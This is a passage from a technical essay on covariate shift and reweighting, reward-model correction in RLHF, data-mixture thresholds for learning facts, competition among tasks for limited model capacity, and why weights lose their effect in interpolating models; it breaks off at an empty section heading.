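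Correction weights would choose the good model, but Amortila and colleagues want a method that works when the designer knows nothing about the target distribution. They propose *disagreement-based regression*, which compares each model $f$ with every rival $g$ in the class, counting only the inputs where the two differ by at least a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_f \max_g \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau} \Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2 - (g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big].$$

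With $\tau = 3\varepsilon = 0.15$, the two models in the example differ by more than the threshold only inside the small region, where the bad model has a clearly larger error. The bad model is exactly right elsewhere, but that no longer counts because the good model is nearly right there too. In general, the method's target error is at most $17\varepsilon^2$ plus a term that vanishes with more data, however large $C$ is. But the threshold makes the objective neither smooth nor convex, and Amortila and colleagues do not expect it to be computationally tractable as it stands.

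Their lower bound is a worst case, and the error can be much smaller in an ordinary problem such as the parabola. The line $2x - 0.5$ is never more than 0.5 from the curve on $[0,2]$, so $\varepsilon^2 = 0.25$, and the density ratio reaches $C = 9$. An amplified error of $C\varepsilon^2$ would be 2.25, but the unweighted line has a target risk of 0.260, only slightly above $\varepsilon^2$. To reach the worst case, the class must contain a model whose errors fall almost entirely in regions that the target distribution weights heavily, and a line is not flexible enough for that. The unweighted line's risk is still about four times that of the best line for the target.

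If some model in the class is close to the truth only on average over the training data, and not at every input, no method that must return a model from the class can always avoid the amplification.

### Correcting part of the way

To make the weighted fit less noisy, Shimodaira *tempered* the correction weights, raising the density ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 (equal weights) and 1 (full correction).

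In the parabola example, the upper interval's correction weight is 81 times the lower's. Raising the weights to the power of one half reduces this ratio to 9, which puts half the total weight on each interval and gives the line $2x - 0.667$. If the outcomes also contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, its effect on the fitted line adds a multiple of $\sigma^2/n$ to the target risk in large samples, and the multiple rises with the power.

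| Power | Target risk of the limiting line | Added by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.260 | $5.7\,\sigma^2/n$ |
| 1/2 | 0.089 | $8.2\,\sigma^2/n$ |
| 1 | 0.063 | $12.5\,\sigma^2/n$ |

With 400 examples and a noise variance of 4, the totals are about 0.32, 0.17 and 0.19, so the middle power is best. With 4,000 examples, they are about 0.27, 0.10 and 0.08, so full correction is best. These totals exclude the irreducible noise in new outcomes, which is the same for every line, and the smaller variation due to which inputs are sampled.

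The general version in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* has the same form as White's covariance. For a fixed power $\lambda$, the least-squares fit converges to the minimizer for the tempered weights, and the middle matrix of its covariance contains the density ratio raised to $2\lambda$. Raising the power tends to bring the limit closer to the intended minimizer, though not every increase does, and it makes large ratios inflate the variance more. In a misspecified class, any fixed power below 1 will usually leave an error that more data won't remove, so the power should approach 1 as the data grow.

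Clipping also limits the weights, by replacing every weight above a threshold with the threshold itself. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that when the density ratio is unbounded, clipping can restore nearly the best possible rate of convergence if the threshold rises with the sample size at the right speed. For a class with finitely many parameters and a badly unbounded ratio, under their weakest smoothness assumption, clipping improves the rate at which the guaranteed error shrinks from $n^{-1/4}$ to almost $n^{-1/2}$, so halving that error takes about 4 times as much data instead of 16. Because the threshold keeps rising, the fit still converges to the intended minimizer.

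Estimating the ratio is especially hard when it has no upper limit. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, start from the *relative* density ratio, which compares the target distribution with a mixture of target and training inputs:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x) + 1 - \alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target's share of the mixture, and $\phi$ can never exceed $1/\alpha$. The method estimates $\phi$ from unlabelled inputs, truncates the estimate, and converts the result back to an estimate of $w$. Its guarantee of near-optimal accuracy requires the number of unlabelled inputs to grow as a power of the number of labelled examples. The method is therefore most useful when unlabelled inputs are much easier to collect than labels.

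### Averaging over powers and ignoring irrelevant shifts

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* fits the model with several powers, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and averages the fits rather than choosing one. The averaging weights are chosen to minimize the distance between the averaged prediction and the fully corrected one on target inputs, plus a penalty for variance. The distance stands in for bias.

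When the class is misspecified, the error of this average approaches that of the best possible average of the same fits, under conditions that include a bounded density ratio. When the class is correct, the averaging weights concentrate near a power of 0, provided that the multiplier on the variance penalty grows with the sample size. The method thus moves towards whichever extreme suits the class, and the user doesn't need to know whether the class is correct. The proofs cover only linear models with a fixed number of inputs under squared loss.

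One of its simulations fits a straight line to 50 examples from the wave-like function $\sin(x)/x$, with training inputs centred on 1 and target inputs on 2. Raising the weights to an intermediate power gives the lowest error, as in the calculation for the parabola. In larger simulations, equal weights do well when samples are small and noise is high, and stronger correction becomes more competitive as the noise falls.

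The method's test on real data used a linear model trained on American births in 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. In each of 1,000 repetitions, each method's squared error was compared with that of the best method. With 50 labelled births, the excess was 0.0103 squared kilograms for averaging, 0.0112 for equal weights and 0.0142 for full correction. With 200, it was 0.0005, 0.0009 and 0.0010. Averaging had the smallest excess at every sample size, and equal weights always beat full correction, but the differences are tiny. Populations eight years apart may not differ enough for the bias that full correction removes to outweigh the variance it adds.

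Part of that variance may bring no benefit. Suppose that each example in the parabola problem also has a second input, unrelated to the outcome and to $x$, which is normally distributed with variance 1 and whose mean is 0 in training and 1 in use. The full density ratio includes this change. The intended line stays the same, but the error due to noise under full correction rises by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$, from $12.5\,\sigma^2/n$ to about $34\,\sigma^2/n$.

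*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* avoids this problem by first learning a representation that keeps only what predicts the outcome. It then estimates the density ratio between training and target inputs within that representation, and finally fits the weighted predictor. Inputs with the same representation share one weight, which averages out the irrelevant variation. The ratio is also easier to estimate, because the difficulty grows with the dimension of the representation rather than that of the original input.

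The method depends on the representation keeping all relevant information. If it discards a predictive input whose distribution has changed, the chance of each outcome given the representation may differ between training and use. Covariate shift then no longer holds in the reduced space, and no weighting based on the representation can fully make up for the lost information. The error bound includes a term for this lost information. On six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of four variants with different parts switched on or off.

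### Reward models trained on old answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the target distribution keeps moving. Developers first train a language model to imitate example answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. As the language model changes, its answers drift away from the ones people compared. The scores keep rising, but the quality of the answers stalls or falls, a problem called *overoptimization*.

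In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) interpret this as covariate shift with a misspecified model. They assume that the reward model's class does not generally contain the true human reward. Even with unlimited comparisons, training on the original answers then gives the best approximation for those answers, which may not be the best for the new ones. The learner causes the shift here, as it does when it selects its own training examples.

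Correction weights are unusually easy to define in this setting, because a language model assigns a probability to every answer. Let $\pi_1$ be the original model and $\pi_i$ the current one. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $a$ and rejected answer $b$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a \mid x)\,\pi_i(b \mid x)}{\pi_1(a \mid x)\,\pi_1(b \mid x)}.$$

The probability of the prompt and the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ are the same under both models, so they cancel. The developer can retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with these weights, without collecting new answers or judgements. Retraining after every update would take too much compute, so Ackermann and colleagues do it after every 100,000 answers generated in training. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, and at the same point they change that reference from the original language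 model to the current one, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near the current one.

The first test of the idea used a small problem in which an action is a point in a square and the reward has several peaks. The reward model had only four hidden units, so limited capacity was one source of its error. With full correction weights, three rounds of training brought the behaviour close to the best possible, while ordinary training stalled. This experiment is the clearest evidence for the mechanism because the model class was certainly too small and the weights were the true ratios.

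The language-model experiments used summaries of online posts and short chatbot answers. A larger reward model, instead of people, labelled the comparisons and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of answers that the larger model preferred to the reference answers. The corrected runs trained the reward model three times.

| Task and language model | Ordinary training | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
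| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

Only the first row averages several runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge instead, the rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra retraining lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes.

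The full procedure clearly helped, but it is less clear that the weights were the reason. The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its words or parts of words, so the ratios can be extremely large or small. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tempered them by raising them to the power 0.001. They also used a relative ratio that could not exceed 10, so the largest possible weight was $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair of answers that had become $e^{100}$ times less likely would still have a weight of about 0.90. These weights are close to equal, and far from the full correction that the theory calls for. Powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% in single runs, with no clear trend as the power increased.

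The ablation, which tested parts of the procedure separately in single runs, supports the same conclusion. Ordinary training reached 59.6%, and the full procedure reached 71.7%. Changing the reference model for the penalty but keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights or from retraining itself, because a new reward model may have different flaws from the one the language model had learned to exploit. No reported run retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would have separated the two explanations.

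## How data weights divide a limited capacity among tasks

A line fitted to a parabola over two intervals has one slope for both. Similarly, a large network has one set of parameters for many tasks, such as translating, recalling facts and writing code. If it has too few parameters to do them all well, the data weights affect how well it does each task and can determine whether it learns a task at all.

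### Telling three limits apart

A model may do badly at a task because it has too few parameters, because its input lacks necessary information, or because it has had too little training. Data weights matter in each case, but the remedies differ.

Translation gives an example of missing information. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) trained networks to translate English into both German and Chinese, with a marker before each English sentence to indicate the output language. Without the marker, the same sentence could have a German answer in one example and a Chinese answer in another. Under log loss, the best a network could do would be to give each language a probability equal to its share of the weight, and extra parameters could not improve on that.

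When the weights matter only because training was too short, longer training removes the difference they make, as in the earlier model with a separate number for each situation. If a model has too few parameters, the tasks still conflict after longer training, but a larger model can remove the conflict. Fernandes and colleagues isolated the effect of too few parameters by training their networks to near convergence, on at least 600 million sentences for each language pair.

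A network may also have enough parameters for a good solution that training never finds, as Howe and Wingate (2026) showed in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. They encoded half of their training text with one set of word codes and half with another, so the data resembled two unrelated languages. After a million training steps, the network's loss was still higher than that of a network trained with a single set of codes. But when the two codes for each word started with the same values, the network did as well as with a single set. The higher loss therefore came from the training procedure rather than a shortage of parameters.

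### How a fixed budget makes tasks compete

Suppose that a model divides a total capacity $M$ among its tasks, and that task $i$ has weight $w_i$ and loss $L_i(m_i)$ when it receives capacity $m_i$. Ideal training then solves

$$\min_{m_1,\dots,m_k}\;\sum_i w_i L_i(m_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i m_i \le M.$$

The *marginal value* of capacity for task $i$ is $-w_i L_i'(m_i)$, the amount by which one more unit would lower the weighted loss. If two tasks had different marginal values, moving capacity from the task with the lower value to the task with the higher value would reduce the weighted loss. At the minimum, all partly learned tasks therefore have the same marginal value, and a task gets no capacity if its first unit would have a lower marginal value than that.

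For many tasks, the loss falls roughly as a power of the capacity $m_i$ the task receives, $L_i(m_i) = C_i + A_i m_i^{-a}$. The first units of capacity reduce the loss very steeply, so every task gets some. The weighted total loss is lowest when an extra unit of capacity would reduce it equally on every task, which makes each task's share proportional to $(w_iA_i)^{1/(1+a)}$, where $w_i$ is the task's weight. For two equally hard tasks with $a = 0.3$, a task with 10% of the weight gets about 16% of the capacity, and a small change in weight shifts the division only slightly.

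Fernandes and colleagues found this kind of smooth trade-off in more than 200 translation networks with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. They varied the share $p$ of training examples that came from each language pair, and measured how the test loss fell with the number of parameters $N$:

$$L_i(N;p) \approx \beta_{p,i}\,N^{-\alpha_i} + L_\infty^{(i)}.$$

Changing $p$ changed only the factor $\beta$. The exponent and the lowest attainable loss stayed about the same.

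They also estimated each language pair's effective number of parameters, meaning the size at which a network trained on that pair alone would reach the same loss. This was a constant fraction of the network at every size. For translation out of English, the fraction was roughly the pair's share of the examples, and it differed little between similar target languages (German and French) and dissimilar ones (German and Chinese). The fraction exceeded the share when the share was small. With 5% of the examples, German had the equivalent of more than 15% of the network. For translation into English, a pair with 5% of the examples had the equivalent of more than 30%, so much of what the network learned must have been useful for both pairs.

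The calculation above also gives fractions that do not depend on model size when the tasks have the same exponent. If the exponents differ, the task with the smaller exponent takes a growing share of capacity as the model grows, because the marginal value of capacity falls more slowly for that task.

### A threshold for learning facts

The trade-off can also be sudden. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mixture of FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text, and biographies of many invented people. The biographies gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, in sentences of varying wording. Because these facts are random, a model can learn them only by memorization. The researchers tested each model by giving it the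 start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthplace is", and checking whether it completed the fact exactly.

The *mixing ratio* $r$ is the biographies' share of the training tokens (words or parts of words). The table gives the accuracy of a model with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Mixing ratio | Facts recalled |
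|---|---|
| 10%, 15% or 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Models with 410 million parameters, trained on a mix containing 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% of the data or less, but reached 80% at a mixing ratio of 40%. At each of four mixing ratios from 10% to 40%, small models recalled almost nothing, and accuracy rose quickly to above 60% once the model passed a threshold size. This threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the data.

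Gu and colleagues checked whether the models only needed more training. At a ratio $r$ of 20%, they trained the smaller model 16 times as long, on 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy remained near zero, as it did when they trained the larger model four times as long and each biography appeared about 200 times. In the smaller model, the steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to $1/r$ at high ratios, but at least exponentially in $1/r$ at low ones. An experiment cannot distinguish a fact that a model will never learn from one that would take impractically long to learn, but the difference hardly matters in practice.

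The threshold also appeared in the loss on biographies, so it was not just an effect of requiring exact answers. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters had similar thresholds for smaller sets of biographies, but they were trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively. That was probably too little training for models of their size, so these results are weaker evidence about capacity.

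### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who first takes whatever is worth most per unit of space. They measure capacity in bits of information about the data. Let $H$ be the number of bits needed to store all the facts, and let $p$ be the frequency of each fact within the biographies. A model trained only on biographies then has a loss of

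$$C + p\,\max(H - M,\,0).$$

Each stored bit lowers the loss by the same amount, $p$, so larger models learn proportionally more facts, with no threshold.

In a mixture, a bit spent on facts is worth $rp$ until the model has stored them all. Let $F(m)$ be the loss on web text when the model spends $m$ bits on it. One more bit is worth $(1-r)(-F'(m))$, which shrinks as $m$ grows. The model should therefore spend its whole capacity on web text as long as

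$$(1-r)\,(-F'(M)) > rp.$$

Raising $r$ or enlarging the model eventually reverses the inequality. From that point, all extra capacity goes to facts until the model has stored them all, and then to web text again.

For example, suppose the web loss is $100/m$ and storing all the facts takes 10 units of capacity, where each unit lowers the fact loss by 0.1. A model with 100 units divides them as follows.

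| Weight on facts | Units for facts | Facts stored | Web loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0 | none | 1.00 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 51% | 1.05 |
| 11% | 10 | all | 1.11 |

When facts have a weight of 9%, the last of the model's 100 units is worth $0.91 \times 100/100^2 = 0.0091$ if spent on web text and 0.0090 if spent on facts, so the model stores no facts. At 11%, a unit spent on facts is worth 0.0110, and the model does best by storing all of them. Enlarging the model from 100 units to 111 while keeping the weight at 9% also takes it from storing no facts to storing all of them.

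The change is steep here but not quite a jump, because each additional unit of capacity that facts take from web text hurts performance on web text more than the last. A jump would occur with two equally large sets of equally frequent facts if the model had room for only one set. With 49% of the weight on set A, the model should store only set B, and with 51% it should store only set A. At 50%, every way of dividing the capacity between the two sets is equally good.

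If the web loss falls as $C + A\,M^{-\alpha}$, the critical mixing ratio for small $r$ is

$$r_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{A\alpha}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

The frequency that a single fact needs in the whole mixture, $rp$, should therefore be inversely proportional to the model size raised to the power $\alpha+1$. To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with very different frequencies and made the biographies 1% of the data. For each model size, they found the most common group on which accuracy fell below 80%. The measured exponent for this threshold frequency was 1.152, compared with a prediction of 1.283 based on the web loss, for which $\alpha$ was about 0.283. Doubling the model size thus divided the required frequency by about 2.2, compared with a predicted 2.4.

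Published Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models followed a similar pattern on questions about Wikipedia subjects, although its slope varied between families. This evidence is less direct because Gu and colleagues had to use Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often each fact occurred in the training data. They also found a threshold on the task of calculating the slope of the line between two points, so the effect is not limited to recalling facts.

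The theory assumes that training finds the best division of capacity and that the facts and the web text have no information in common. Real sources such as Wikipedia contain material that varies in frequency and difficulty, so each piece may have its own threshold while overall accuracy rises gradually.

### Learning more facts at the same mixing ratio

The critical ratio depends on how often each fact appears, so training on fewer facts can let a model learn them at a lower mixing ratio. With 1.28 million biographies and a model of 410 million parameters, a mixing ratio of 30% left recall near zero and lowered average accuracy on other tasks by about 2%. Gu and colleagues then discarded some of the biographies at random. Keeping 25%, 50% or 56.25% of them raised recall over the full set to 23.5%, 37.5% and 39.8%, respectively, with an acceptable effect on other tasks. When they kept 62.5%,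 recall fell to nearly zero because each fact again appeared too rarely.

Discarding examples is an extreme form of reweighting that gives some facts zero weight and the others more. In the small example with 9% of the weight on facts, discarding half the facts doubles the value of storing each remaining one, so the model stores all the remaining facts instead of none. Under the original weights, the new model's loss is 1.003, up from 1.000, because the first model already minimized that loss. Discarding facts is useful only because the designer cares more about them than the original weights implied.

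Another remedy is to add short versions of the same facts, such as a line containing just a name, a birth date and an occupation. Each fact then takes fewer tokens and can appear more often at the same mixing ratio. Gu and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people, which made up 10% of the data. Adding short versions equal to 10% of the original biographies' length roughly doubled the frequency of the facts, and the model learned 4 times as many. At 30%, the frequency roughly tripled and the model learned 20 times as many. One would expect such disproportionate gains near a threshold.

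### Features that compete for the same dimensions

Three years earlier, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had found a similar competition in how small networks represent their inputs, described in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their networks had to compress a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each number represented a *feature*, a property that an input may or may not have, and an importance weight multiplied the squared error on that feature. These weights apply to parts of the answer instead of whole examples, but like data weights, they multiply terms in the loss.

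A feature could get its own dimension, share dimensions with other features, or not be represented. Sharing, which Elhage and colleagues call *superposition*, works best when features are rarely active together, because they then rarely interfere. A network with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important when all five were always active. It kept four when each feature was inactive 80% of the time, and all five at 90%.

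The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance $I$. Each is active with probability $q$, and when active it takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network can keep one feature and always guess the average for the other, or give them opposite directions, which causes errors only when both are active. The expected losses are

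$$I\left(\tfrac{q}{3}-\tfrac{q^2}{4}\right)\ \text{(keep the first)},\qquad \tfrac{q}{3}-\tfrac{q^2}{4}\ \text{(keep the second)},\qquad (1+I)\,\tfrac{q^2}{6}\ \text{(share)}.$$

If both features are always active, the network should switch from keeping the first feature to keeping the second when $I$ passes 1. If each is active half the time, it should keep only the first when $I$ is below 0.67, divide its capacity between them when $I$ is between 0.67 and 1.5, and keep only the second when $I$ is above 1.5. Elhage and colleagues also observed such abrupt switches in trained networks.

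More recent work finds that the change can look gradual in larger networks. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 features of equal importance and frequency, with about 50 active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features well and others hardly at all. As network width increased, the represented group grew steadily until it included every feature, at a width roughly proportional to $E\log(n/E)$, where $n$ is the number of features and $E$ is the average number active at once. When some features were more common than others, the network represented the common ones first. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that abrupt switches also disappeared in networks made of many specialized subnetworks.

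A task's share of capacity depends on more than its weight. Howe and Wingate trained networks with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people, written as biographies and as questions and answers. A network trained only on the biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts in that format. A network trained on both formats recalled only 18.8% in biography form but answered nearly all the questions. Giving each format its own word codes raised biography recall to 51.5%. Although the facts were the same in both formats, the network did not store them once and use them for both, and the question format took up most of the capacity.

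In another experiment, Howe and Wingate filled half the training data with random tokens, and the network learned English as efficiently as it did without them. Replacing the random tokens with Russian text slowed its learning of English. This fits the marginal-value account, because extra capacity can't improve predictions of random tokens beyond their overall frequencies, so the network devotes almost no capacity to them even when their weight is large.

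### Compromises that no weights can reach

Suppose only three models are possible for two tasks. One has losses of 0 on the first task and 10 on the second, another has 10 and 0, and a balanced model has 6 on both. If the first task has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, the models' weighted losses are $10(1-w)$, $10w$ and 6. One of the first two values is always 5 or less, so the balanced model never has the lowest weighted loss. Yet it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other model does better on one task without doing worse on the other.

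On a graph with one axis for each task's loss, minimizing a weighted sum means sliding a straight line towards the origin until it last touches the set of achievable losses. The weights set the line's slope. If the set's boundary curves towards the origin, changing the weights moves the point of contact smoothly, as in translation. If the boundary is straight, the point jumps from one end to the other, as with the two sets of facts. If the boundary bends away from the origin, the line touches only its ends. *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021) gives the general rule that when the set of achievable losses is convex, every Pareto-optimal point is reachable with some choice of weights, but otherwise some points may be unreachable.

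Limited capacity can put some trade-offs between tasks out of reach of any choice of weights. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied linear networks in which several tasks share one hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as tasks, one model is best for every task, and any positive weights find it. With fewer units, the achievable losses can form several surfaces. In an example with three tasks and one unit, the balanced model lies where the surfaces meet, and no weights reach it. With a single unit, all the best trade-offs lie on one surface only if the signs of some tasks' answers can be reversed so that no two tasks are negatively related.

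One proposed remedy is to choose at random between models. In the example with three models, tossing a coin between the two specialists gives an average loss of 5 on each task, which is better than the balanced model's 6. But each answer may then come from a specialist that does very badly on that task, so randomizing doesn't help a designer who needs every answer to be tolerable. Minimizing the worse of the two losses would select the balanced model directly.

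It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Hu, Xian and colleagues found on a real dataset that specialized methods could reach balanced solutions that weighted sums missed. They also cite earlier experiments in which well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat such methods.

### Whether larger models remove the conflict

A larger model can learn rarer facts. The theory of Gu and colleagues predicts that a model ten times as large needs a fact to appear only one nineteenth as often, while the slope they measured gives one fourteenth. A large enough model has room for every fact on any fixed list. But if web loss keeps falling as a power of capacity, using more capacity for web text always reduces the loss further, so models of every size still fail to learn facts that are rare enough. Increasing model size therefore shifts the competition for capacity to rarer material, at least until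 the model can fit all its training data.

The best mixture may also change with model size. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained models of three sizes on a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Going from the small model to the large one improved mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium, and knowledge 4.3 times as much. They infer that the tasks' shares of capacity change as models grow, whereas in translation the shares were constant. The results could differ because the tasks have different exponents. Learning speed could also be part of the reason, since the figures come from a fixed point early in training.

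Li and colleagues used the division-of-capacity calculation to derive a formula that predicts loss from the mixture and the model size. According to the formula, larger models should be trained on more knowledge data and less mathematics and code. This agrees with the threshold account, in which small models gain almost nothing from adding a little knowledge data.

### Choosing mixtures with small models

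Training a large model on every candidate mixture usually takes too much compute, so developers compare mixtures on small *proxy models* and use the best one for the large model. This works if the ranking of mixtures stays the same as models grow, and several results suggest that it often does. *Domain2Vec* (2025) compared mixtures of web text and knowledge-rich text and found nearly the same ranking at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters on the same test data. *Olmix* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between the rankings from proxies with 30 million parameters and those from models with 1 billion, but only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million. In *MergeMix* (2026), the best mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters also beat a hand-tuned mixture on a model with 16 billion.

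Li and colleagues tested a much larger gap in model size. They fitted their formula on models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million were active for each token, and used it to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion, of which 1.2 billion were active. The average benchmark score was 0.532 with this mixture, compared with 0.514 with a mixture optimized on small models and copied unchanged. This supports adjusting the mixture for model size, but the two methods also differed in other ways that may explain part of the improvement.

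Some proxy failures stem more from training than from capacity. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing training data on small models and on larger models of up to 1 billion parameters, with the larger models tuned separately for each dataset. At the usual learning rates, the small and large models' rankings had a correlation below 0.75, and a small change in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. When the small models were trained at much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) also attributes the poor predictions of tiny proxies for mathematics and code to insufficient training.

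A high correlation across whole mixtures can hide a threshold for a narrow set of facts or skills. The 70-million-parameter model recalled 0.4% of the biographies whether they made up 10% or 20% of its data. A developer using it as a proxy would conclude that the biographies were useless, although a larger model might learn most of them from the same mixture. Proxies of several sizes, with a separate score for each kind of data, are more likely to reveal the threshold than a single small model with one average score.

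## Why weights can lose their effect in networks that fit all their training data

A small change in the weights on training examples can determine whether a model with scarce capacity learns a set of facts at all, but even a huge change may have no effect on a network with capacity to spare. If the network *interpolates*, meaning that it fits every training example exactly, giving some examples a hundred times the weight of others can, after long enough training, produce almost the same model as training without weights.

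### Fitting the examples and representing the truth

A model interpolates if it fits every example in its training set. Realizability is a different condition, which requires some model in the class to match the truth on every possible input. If the truth is a straight line and the outcomes are noisy, the class of straight lines meets this condition, but no line passes through all the points. A large network can pass through all of them, noise included, and still be wrong about new inputs.

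Under squared loss, an interpolating model has zero loss on each training example, so it minimizes the training loss under any positive weights. A large network can usually represent many interpolating models, which give the same outputs on the training examples but differ on other inputs. Since they all have zero training loss whatever the weights, the training procedure determines which one the network reaches. A procedure's tendency to reach some of these models rather than others is called its *implicit bias*, and weights can change the final model only by changing that tendency.

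### Squared loss and the smallest solution

Suppose a linear model has three inputs and one parameter for each. Example A has inputs $(1,0,1)$ and answer 1, and example B has inputs $(0,1,1)$ and answer 0. The parameters $(1-c,\,-c,\,c)$ fit both examples exactly for any number $c$. For a new input $(0,0,1)$, which has only the feature that A and B share, the model predicts $c$, so the training data don't determine this prediction.

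Gradient descent determines which solution the model learns. Each step adds a multiple of A's inputs and a multiple of B's inputs to the parameters, so parameters that start at zero always have the form $(a,\,b,\,a+b)$. The only parameters of this form that fit both examples are $(2/3,\,-1/3,\,1/3)$, which is also the solution with the smallest sum of squares. The weights change the size of the multiples added at each step, but not the form of the parameters. With a learning rate of 0.25, the prediction for the new input after one step is 0.45 if A has 90% of the weight and 0.05 if A has 10%. After 100 steps, both predictions are within 0.001 of 1/3. A model with only the shared input would instead end up predicting A's share of the weight, 0.9 or 0.1.

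*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.) If no training input is a linear combination of the others and the training loss goes to zero, gradient descent reaches a solution that depends only on the examples and the starting point. This holds even if the weights change at every step, as in methods that keep raising the weight of examples the model currently gets wrong. The loss goes to zero if each weight converges to a positive value and the learning rate is small enough. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, fixed weights that balanced the digits, and a method with changing weights all ended at the same parameters.

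The result extends to very wide neural networks, whose parameters move so little in training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. As the width grows, the difference between the outputs of networks trained with and without reweighting shrinks towards zero. In most practical networks the parameters move much more, so the theorem is only suggestive for them.

A penalty on large parameters can restore the effect of weights, but only by making the model fit the training data worse. In the small example, a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared parameters gives a prediction of 0.375 for the new input if A has 90% of the weight, and 0.208 if A has 10%. With 10%, the model predicts 0.60 for A instead of 1. If the penalty's factor is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the two predictions for the new input are 0.334 and 0.331. For wide networks, Zhai and colleagues prove that if penalized training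 still brings the training loss below $\varepsilon$, the outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

### Log loss and the widest margin

Classifiers are usually trained with log loss, which has no finite minimizer when the model can separate the classes. Let $z$ be the model's score for the correct class, which is positive when the model is right. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, or about $e^{-z}$ when $z$ is large. Once every score is positive, doubling the last layer's parameters doubles the scores and lowers the loss, so the parameters keep growing as long as training continues.

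A weight $w$ has less and less influence as they grow, because

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln w)}.$$

Weighting an example by $w$ is therefore like lowering its score by $\ln w$. Even a weight of 256 lowers it by only about 5.5, which is negligible once the scores are in the hundreds.

Suppose a training set has one negative example at $x=-1$ and one positive example at $x=1$, with a weight of 256 on the positive one. The model's score is $\theta x + b$, and it predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. For a given slope $\theta$, the weighted loss is about $256\,e^{-(\theta+b)} + e^{-(\theta-b)}$, which is lowest at $b = \tfrac12\ln 256 \approx 2.8$. The boundary between the classes is then at $x \approx -2.8/\theta$, which is −0.55 when the slope is 5, −0.28 when it is 10 and −0.14 when it is 20. As the slope grows, the boundary approaches 0, halfway between the examples, whatever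 the weight.

The boundary of a linear model generally tends to the *maximum-margin separator*, the boundary farthest from its nearest training example. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a short argument for why weights don't affect this limit. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times. Daniel Soudry and colleagues had proved that unweighted gradient descent tends to the maximum-margin separator, which depends only on where the examples are, so extra copies don't move it.

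### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

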